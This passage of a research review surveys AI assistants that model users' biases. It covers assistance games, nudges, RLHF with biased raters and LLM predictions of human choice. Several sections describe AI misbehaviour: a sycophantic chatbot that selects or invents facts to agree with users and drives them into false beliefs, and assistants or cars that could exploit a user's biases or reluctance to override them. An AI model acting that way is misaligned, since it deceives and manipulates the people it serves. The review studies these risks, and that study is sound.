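A small example shows why an assistant would want this estimate. Suppose the user saw the object three steps before she has to turn, and the right turn scores 1. If she has forgotten the object, she guesses. A reminder takes 0.15 off the score, and she has one step in which to forget it. Direct advice takes off 0.4 and always works. With these made-up penalties, the expected results are as follows.

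| Rate of forgetting | No help | Reminder | Direct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An assistant that considers the three rates equally likely does best by staying silent, with an average result of 0.64. If it knew her rate, it could choose the best option in each row and average 0.70. Learning her rate could therefore improve the average result of this decision by at most 0.06.

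The assistant that Zhu and colleagues trained had the same three options and learned a similar policy. It rarely helped users with θ of 0.3 or less. It gave users between 0.4 and 0.8 many more reminders and some direct advice. For users at 0.9 or above, it relied more on direct advice, because they would forget a reminder almost at once. It tended to remind moderately forgetful users just before they had to turn.

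These results come from favourable conditions. The users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. The assistant also knew the maze and where the user needed to go, so it didn't have to tell goals from biases. The conference paper reports which kinds of help the assistant gave, but doesn't compare the users' results with those from a simpler assistant, such as one that always gives a reminder before the turn.

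### Advice for users with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants or how she is biased. It can only give advice of the form "have you considered doing this?" In their model, the user first chooses an action herself, then uses the softmax choice rule to decide whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. A bias can make good advice seem bad, so the assistant has to consider how its advice will look to her.

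One of their simulated tasks was to manage stocks of three products, much as a baker decides how many croissants to make. The user plans for a single level of demand:

expected demand + bias × standard deviation of demand

If demand averages 40 croissants with a standard deviation of 10, a baker with a bias of 1 plans for 50 and one with a bias of −1 plans for 30. An assistant that didn't account for optimism might conclude that the first baker cares a lot about running out and hardly minds throwing croissants away.

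The table shows the average reward in 20 simulated runs of 50 steps each.

| Who decides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 123.7 |
| The assistant, after watching the user for 10 steps | 165.6 |
| The assistant, with occasional decisions by the user | 163.1 |
| The user, with advice | 185.5 |
| The user with advice, and sometimes the assistant | 175.0 |
| An assistant that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

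An assistant that gave advice did almost as well as one that knew the user's true goal. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advising over acting for the user to her ability to reject bad suggestions, since nobody stops an assistant that acts on a wrong guess. This protection depends on the user recognising bad advice, and some biases would make her accept it.

To test whether inferring the user's bias helped, De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant with versions that assumed every user was optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased. Users did significantly better when the assistant inferred the bias. The table doesn't show this effect because the assistants that took over after watching the user also tried to infer the bias.

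The result was similar in a second task, planning a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated tourists refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Assistants that assumed all tourists did this, or that none did, gave significantly worse help after 11 interactions than one that inferred whether the tourist did. Letting the assistant change the plan directly also helped, because it could then add a sight that the tourist refused to consider. But this removes the tourist's protection of being able to say no.

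### When the best suggestion does harm

An assistant can leave a user worse off than no help, even when she is free to reject its suggestions. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example in which this happens when the assistant suggests the best action at every step.

Their example is an abstract diagram, but we can picture it as a walk. A woman can take a valley path, worth 0.5 to her, or climb to a ridge. From the ridge, the path on the right leads to a view worth 1 and the path on the left leads into a bog worth −1. Without help she would take the valley path, and if she found herself on the ridge, she would choose a path at random. The assistant suggests the best route, which is to climb the ridge and then go right. She follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have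 done alone. Her expected result is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × [α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0] = (1 − α)/2 + α²

At α = 0.25 this is 0.44, less than the 0.5 she would get without help. Advice leaves her better off only if α is above 0.5. Advice can hurt because she may accept the first suggestion and then ignore the second, which leaves her guessing on a ridge she would not have climbed on her own.

To avoid this, the assistant can include her likely response in its own planning. In place of the usual transition probabilities, it uses

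α × p(next state | suggestion) + (1 − α) × p(next state | what she would do alone)

It then looks for the best suggestions under these probabilities. When α is below 0.5, it recommends the valley. Dieckow and Murena prove that this kind of assistance never leaves the user worse off on average if the assistant's model of her is right, because the assistant could suggest whatever she would have done anyway.

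In a small grid world with simulated users, suggestions that allowed for the user's behaviour earned more than suggesting the theoretically best actions, especially when users seldom took advice. An assistant that had to learn about the user as it made suggestions still did much better than one that always suggested the best action, for values of α up to 0.3. In a version where users became less likely to accept suggestions over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

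Greatly overestimating how often the user would accept advice did the most damage. This fits the walk example, where an assistant that wrongly treats the walker as compliant sends her up the ridge. If it wrongly treats her as stubborn, it recommends the valley, and she only misses the chance of a better result.

### Proposals that are hard to check

People may also reject a suggestion because they can't easily tell whether it is good. A programmer might accept a small correction to her code but reject a complete reorganisation, even if the reorganisation would be better, because she would need all afternoon to check it. Zhu and colleagues model this in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. The probability that the user accepts a proposal is

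1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [value gain − ρ × checking cost]))

The value gain is how much she would prefer the proposed version to the current one. The checking cost grows with the size of the change, and ρ measures how much this cost deters her. She is more likely to accept than reject if the value gain exceeds ρ times the checking cost, and κ measures how consistently she responds to the difference between the two.

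A rejection could therefore mean that she dislikes the change or that she doesn't want to check it. To choose good proposals later, the assistant needs to learn ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that the single proposal that reveals most about ρ is one she will probably reject, as long as the effort of checking eventually grows faster than the value gained.

In the illustration, a change of size d adds d in value and has a checking cost of d², with ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The last column below shows Fisher information, which measures how well her response distinguishes between nearby values of ρ.

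| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

A small change reveals little about ρ because anyone can easily check it, and so does a very large one, because almost everyone would reject it. Her response is hardest to predict at size 2, but it depends more on ρ at size 3, which more than makes up for the lower chance that she accepts the change.

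The theorem doesn't mean that an assistant should make proposals it expects the user to reject. Zhu and colleagues designed a planner that considers two proposals at a time, including what it would learn from each possible response to the first. In one simulation, users wanted to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant had five proposals to get them there. When checking took a lot of effort, the planner succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the user but considered only the next proposal. An assistant that had complete information about the user succeeded 99% of the time. The planner had no advantage when checking took less effort, and little advantage when steps that suited every user were already valuable.

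A second simulation tested whether the planner benefited from anticipating what it would learn. The planner could make only two proposals, and it always used the first to find out which goal the user preferred. It reached that goal 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. However, users valued the other goal almost as much, so the average value of the outcome rose only from 4.54 to 4.73. In both simulations, the users followed the same acceptance formula that the assistant assumed, and nobody has yet shown that real programmers or writers do.

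### Building houses without a theory of the user

Laidlaw and colleagues used recordings to learn how people behave, instead of specifying their biases. Their assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, but only the user sees the blueprint. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games usually had around ten or fewer.

The assistant uses a neural network to predict what the house will look like and what the user will do next, then searches through possible actions using these predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with simulated users, so they first had to choose a user model. They tried eight models of three types. Two chose actions to maximise reward, and one of them approximated the softmax choice rule. Three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five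 people. The table compares four of the models with real people.

| User model | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes | Error in predicting people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, roughly softmax | 96% | 12.23 |
| Maximises reward by searching ahead | 97% | 6.85 |
| Imitates people | 17% | 1.89 |
| Imitates people and plans | 44% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 42% | – |

User models that maximised reward built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximising models were the least helpful, and those trained with the combined models were the most helpful.

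This is good evidence that a realistic user model matters, even though the best models did not explicitly represent memory, beliefs or biases. These models can reproduce a typical slip without identifying its cause. That may be enough for building houses, where the assistant can correct a misplaced block. The models are less useful if the right help depends on the cause, as with the user who needs either a reminder or an instruction.

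Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their best assistant on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, for example, it removed several others.

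The trial shows that the whole method works with real people, at least in a small group. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the user model, because no one in the trial used an assistant trained with a worse user model. Participants could also see the blueprint, so they had little chance to act on false beliefs about the goal.

### Wrong user models and real people

In most of these studies, the simulated users matched the assistant's model of them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the user model is wrong, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. Zhu and colleagues say that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users. For example, a careful person with a good memory might go back to check the room to be sure. An assistant that can explain this only as forgetting would give her reminders she doesn't need.

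Some evidence suggests that an assistant can still help when its model of the user is wrong. Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant on a user who acted at random, and it did about as well as an assistant that always suggested the best action. This is a fairly mild test, because random behaviour has no hidden pattern that could mislead the assistant. The Minecraft assistants usually helped simulated users they had not trained with, but how much they helped depended on the model used in training.

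*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistants that treat a user's actions as deliberate signals. If a user picks up a red block, such an assistant may conclude that she chose it to show what she wants to build. This lets the assistant learn quickly from a user who really is signalling, but the paper notes earlier concerns that such assistants may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the user is signalling.

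The most convincing evidence from people concerns teaching. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor for a three-step Mouselab task. Each click to reveal a reward cost $1, and the largest gains and losses were at the end. They calculated the resource-rational strategy, which is to look at the possible destinations first and stop as soon as one holds the highest possible reward. After a poor click, the tutor made people wait and showed them where they should have clicked.

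Everyone then took the same test without help. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the best possible score, people who had used the tutor averaged 94.4. Those who had practised without feedback averaged 77.0, and those who had been told only which move they should have made averaged 73.5. On a harder task with five steps, the averages were 74.6, 57.5 and 57.0, in the same order. In another experiment, the benefit was still there a day later.

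This shows that a model of costly thinking can help real people more than telling them the right move, at least when the aim is for them to do better on their own. But the tutor taught everyone the same strategy and did not estimate anyone's individual limits. The explanation was only part of why the tutor worked. A later experiment suggested that the unpleasant wait after a bad click was especially important.

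These results, like those of the Lunar Lander experiment by Reddy and colleagues, suggest that a model of limits that people share can be useful. In that experiment, help based on players' mistaken expectations greatly reduced crashes. In both cases, one model served everybody. The case for inferring each user's own limits still rests mainly on simulations.

### Who decides what is a mistake

An assistant that models its user's limits has to treat some of her choices as mistakes, and she may disagree. We can't separate a user's goals from her biases by her behaviour alone, so this judgement always depends partly on the designer's assumptions. Those assumptions are easy to defend for the forgetful user in the maze, because she would agree that she took the wrong turn as soon as she saw where it led, but harder to defend for someone who eats a donut on the way to a vegetarian cafe.

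*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) adapts that example to a self-driving car. A man who wants to eat healthily asks the car to take him to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a donut shop, where he would take the wheel and stop. If the car can predict this, it can propose a detour that takes two steps longer. The man can override the car at any time, but he finds this a nuisance and may accept the two extra steps instead.

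One argument for the detour is that the man asked to go to the restaurant and would regret the donut. Çelikok and colleagues also require that the machine never remove any of his options. But the detour works partly because overriding the car is a nuisance, and a car could exploit his reluctance to override it and take him somewhere he didn't ask to go. The car would respect his choice more if it told him why it was taking the detour.

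A model of how people think can be used to help them or to steer them. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) calculated which information to make easier to look up so that people would choose better with less effort. In an experiment with a version of Mouselab, people did so. The researchers' objective combined the quality of the decision with the effort of making it, but they point out that a designer could use the same model to maximise the probability that people choose a particular option. De Peuter and Kaski similarly warn that an assistant with an accurate user model could exploit the user's biases to weaken her control.

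Even a well-meant nudge can do harm when people want different things. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that we can't evaluate a nudge without considering its context, because it makes one option more likely and every other option less likely. Suppose a nudge makes everyone 20 percentage points more likely to put extra money into a pension. If 80% of people gain 1 from doing so and the other 20% lose 5 because they needed the money for debts, the average effect is

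0.2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) = −0.04

The nudge does harm on average, although the choice it encourages is right for most people. An assistant that knows its users well could avoid this by nudging only those who would benefit, but it would have to identify them correctly.

Another way to avoid the problem is to improve people's judgement without steering their choices. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which target behaviour, from "boosts", which target competence. The planning tutor is a boost, since people can use the strategy for any goal. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes that AI systems ask questions that help people think for themselves. These approaches take more of the user's time, and they suit some limits better than others, since someone who forgets everything within a step won't remember the lesson.

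Users can also choose their own nudges, which Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, call self-nudging. The smoker could ask her assistant to leave cigarettes off her shopping list. Her request would also be evidence that she wants to quit, which the assistant couldn't infer from her smoking alone. But people who don't foresee their temptations, like Alice on her way to the cafe, wouldn't think to ask. An assistant could show Alice how often she had set out for the cafe and ended up eating donuts, and let her decide whether those were mistakes.

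## Language-model assistants and fallible users

Most of the assistants discussed so far contain a model of the user that somebody designed. Language-model assistants have no such designed model, and their assumptions about human error come from training, which usually includes people's ratings of their answers.

### When the raters are wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers train a reward model whose scores explain these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually assume that raters choose by the softmax rule, with the scores as the values and the same β for every rater and question.

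*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* illustrates the problem with a question from Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If three raters in four make this mistake and β is 1, the best-fitting score for the wrong answer is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the score for the right one. As with the smoker who wants to quit, neither a different fixed β nor more data would correct this. The language model then learns to repeat the mistake because the wrong answer scores higher.

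The paper, from May 2026, proposes a lower β for ratings that look biased. A second language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and the rating's β becomes

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A choice with D = 0.9 then has a β of 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98. If the three raters who answered the Linda problem wrongly each have a β of 0.02 and the one who answered correctly has 0.98, the best-fitting score for the right answer is now 3.6 units higher than the score for the wrong one. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps almost full weight.

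The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to elicit 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters chose the biased answer at different rates. Before this training, Mistral-7B, a small open language model, answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with altered β |
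|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than β = 1. On a smaller set of 21 questions, the method again did much better than a fixed β, but with so few questions, its gain of 8 percentage points over the untrained model could be due to chance.

The improvement depended on how well the second model recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with over 85% accuracy, altering β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 points. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. When most raters are wrong, the correct answers must come largely from the model that judges them. Relying on that model is reasonable for questions with a known answer, like the one about Linda, but harder to justify when people rate tone or usefulness, because the model could mistake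 a preference for a bias. The experiment involved no real raters, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

### How rational language models expect people to be

A language model also has to predict what people will do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 or earlier could predict 9,831 choices between gambles that thousands of people had already made. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, but only 0.61 with what people chose. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational but less accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what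 humans had chosen.

Researchers also tested whether language models could infer preferences from choices. Someone who chooses a sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who chooses it over only one. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational Bayesian model. The language models therefore seem to share people's assumption that others choose rationally. This could make their predictions look convincing to us even when they are wrong.

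Newer models make more rational choices, at least when choosing between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximise expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, and only 0.14 for people, probably because gambles of this kind bring out human departures from this standard. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference between the models.

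*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) found that the newer model stayed closer to expected value in six of seven model families. Most of the older models calculated the expected values correctly but then chose the option with the lower one.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the context suggested pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, as when it suggested a routine purchase. People shift in the same direction, and the theory that Sun and colleagues tested says they do so because they pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both more attention to quality and less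 to price, so a model can make a human-like choice for other reasons. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether models can predict people's biased choices, something we can't learn from how a model itself gambles or shops. A chatbot gave each of 1,648 people one of six classic decision problems, after either an easy conversation or a demanding one. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether a bias would appear in 9 of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation, while GPT-5 did so in only 4. But GPT-4.1 often exaggerated the biases, the opposite of the error that Liu and colleagues found. In one problem, people's choices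 depended on how the chatbot described two plans with equivalent outcomes. After the demanding conversation, the size of this effect was 0.73 for people and 2.45 in GPT-4.1's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no effect.

Giving GPT-4.1 the earlier conversation raised its accuracy on individual investment decisions from 62% to 76%. But accuracy across the tasks hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' replies with random text, so the model seems to have relied on the form of the conversation rather than learning about the user from what they said.

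Even the best recent models underestimate how much people differ. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares 20 models, Claude Opus 5's predicted answers varied only 53% as much as people's real answers. The figure was 63% for GPT 5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assistant that underestimates these differences might suit a typical user but misunderstand an unusual one.

Models that imitate particular people, known as digital twins, also tend to be too rational. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins knew more than the people they imitated and were more likely to give the correct answer, even though their developers had supplied the people's results on many cognitive tests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins behaved less like human decision-makers than like the perfectly rational "economic man". However, simulations aren't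 always more rational than people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a forecasting task in which people overreact to news when conditions are stable and underreact when they are unstable. The models reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the best forecast in stable conditions but further from it in unstable ones.

Newer models therefore differ from those of 2024 in that they gamble more rationally, exaggerate some human biases and do not show others. None of these studies repeats the gamble-prediction test on a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether the original finding still holds.

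### Teaching language models to infer preferences

Training an assistant to imitate an ideal Bayesian can improve its understanding of its user. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models recommended flights to simulated users over several rounds and had to learn from each choice what the user cared about, such as price or the number of stops. Ordinary language models improved little after the first round, while a program that applied Bayes' rule kept improving. Training language models on that program's predictions helped more than training them on the correct answers, even though the program's early guesses were often wrong. The trained models also got better at recommending hotels and products. But the program inferred only users' preferences, not their biases, so imitating it would not teach an assistant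 to recognise when a user has made a mistake.

Another approach, used in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, combines a model trained on images and text, which proposes what a person might be trying to do, with a planner, which calculates how likely the person's actions would be under each proposal. This hybrid generalised from a few demonstrations better than image-and-text models did on their own. For the woman with the lost phone, a language model could suggest that she might be looking for her phone, her glasses or her keys, and inverse planning could compare how well each goal explains her steps. The language model's suggestions help because Bayes' rule can't give any probability to a goal that isn't among those considered.

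### How flattery can mislead a Bayesian

People often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings can also make an assistant flatter its users. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user of a flattering chatbot and found that she can become confident of something false even though she applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

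Suppose a user initially assigns a 50% probability to the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% confident in the claim, she states it 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
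4. She updates her beliefs on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Each report in favour of the claim multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. The probability that the next report favours the claim is

π × her confidence in the claim + (1 − π) × 0.4

The table shows what happens when π is 0.6. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that estimated this rate at 50–70% for leading models.

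| Reports for the claim minus reports against it | Her confidence in the claim | Chance that the next report favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 77% | 62% |
| 6 | 92% | 71% |
| 12 | 99% | 76% |

With an impartial chatbot, the last column would always be 40%, and she would usually learn the truth. With this chatbot, a single misleading report makes the next one more likely than not to mislead her too. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything, and if the first few reports had pointed the other way, it would have helped her become confident of the truth.

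Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when π was 1. Even a π of 0.1 made it significantly more common. A chatbot that made up random claims without regard to the user's opinion did less harm.

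Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. If two facts are available and each independently has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance that at least one does. A flattering chatbot can therefore find a true but misleading fact most times the user states that claim.

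The user described so far updates her beliefs ideally, but her model of the chatbot is misspecified because it doesn't allow for flattery. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to infer how often it does. She went wrong much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the flattery rate π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher rates, the flattery was easier to detect. Flattery was harder for her to notice, and misled her more often, when the chatbot could report only true facts than when it could invent claims.

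If a Bayesian starts from even odds and her model is correct, her chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a false claim is at most 1 in 99. For the warned user, this limit applies to her average chance across all the rates of flattery she considered possible. The more dramatic results therefore depend on the user not suspecting flattery. Even a small risk could affect many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

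The spiral also requires her to keep revealing her opinion and to have no other source of information. An honest friend would tend to move her beliefs back towards the truth, though Chandra and colleagues did not simulate such a friend.

Chandra and colleagues also cite nearly 300 documented cases of real people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In two well-known cases, the users came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued. In other studies, some people became more sceptical when they noticed flattery, while others accepted or welcomed it. The documented cases show that false confidence can develop during such conversations, but they don't show that flattery caused it or that the users reasoned well. The simulation shows that false confidence can develop without poor reasoning, even though the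 simulated user would seem to have confirmation bias to someone who read only her messages.

### Advice that repeats what the user already knows

The unsuspecting user treats the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own opinion. People can make a similar mistake with an honest AI that has seen the same evidence they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If one of them raises an alarm, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do so from independent evidence, it is 83%. But if the AI has only repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the two alarms as independent will believe it is 83%.

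Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of advice is the difference between two quantities:

reduction in error = value of the advice if used well − penalty for misuse

The value is how much the advice would reduce the expected error of an ideal Bayesian who knew everything else the user knows. The penalty is the expected distance between the user's decision and the ideal Bayesian's. The equation is exact for squared error and some related measures. The value can't be negative, because an ideal Bayesian could ignore useless advice. Advice therefore does harm only when the penalty is larger than the value.

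To work out the penalty for double-counting, Amin and colleagues consider someone estimating a quantity from three sources: prior knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's advice. They measure the strength of each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, and call the three precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she treats the advice as independent of her own evidence, her expected squared error is

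1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would make if the evidence were independent. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the advice contains less new information and partly because she counts some evidence twice.

Suppose a user's prior knowledge and her own evidence each have a precision of 1, and the AI's advice has a precision of 0.5. Her expected squared error is 0.5 without the AI. If she uses the advice, her error depends on how much it overlaps with what she already knows.

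| Share of the AI's evidence she already has | Value if used well | Penalty for misuse | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.007 | 0.035 | −0.028 |

When the overlap is below 50%, the advice always helps in this model, even if she double-counts. Above 50%, it helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

With an overlap of 80%, the AI's evidence would have to be more than 1.2 times as strong as hers. At that strength, the AI would make smaller errors alone than she would with its help. Amin and colleagues show that a sufficiently strong AI always does better alone than a person who double-counts its advice, but they assume that she never learns how much the evidence overlaps. If she knew the overlap, adding her own evidence would never increase the expected error.

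These results are theorems about an idealised user. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. That finding is consistent with the theory, but they leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work.

One suggestion is to train AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what people already know. An assistant could also tell its user which of its reasons rest on information she gave it and which are new. To choose the most useful advice for a particular user, the assistant would need to know what she has seen and what she still remembers.
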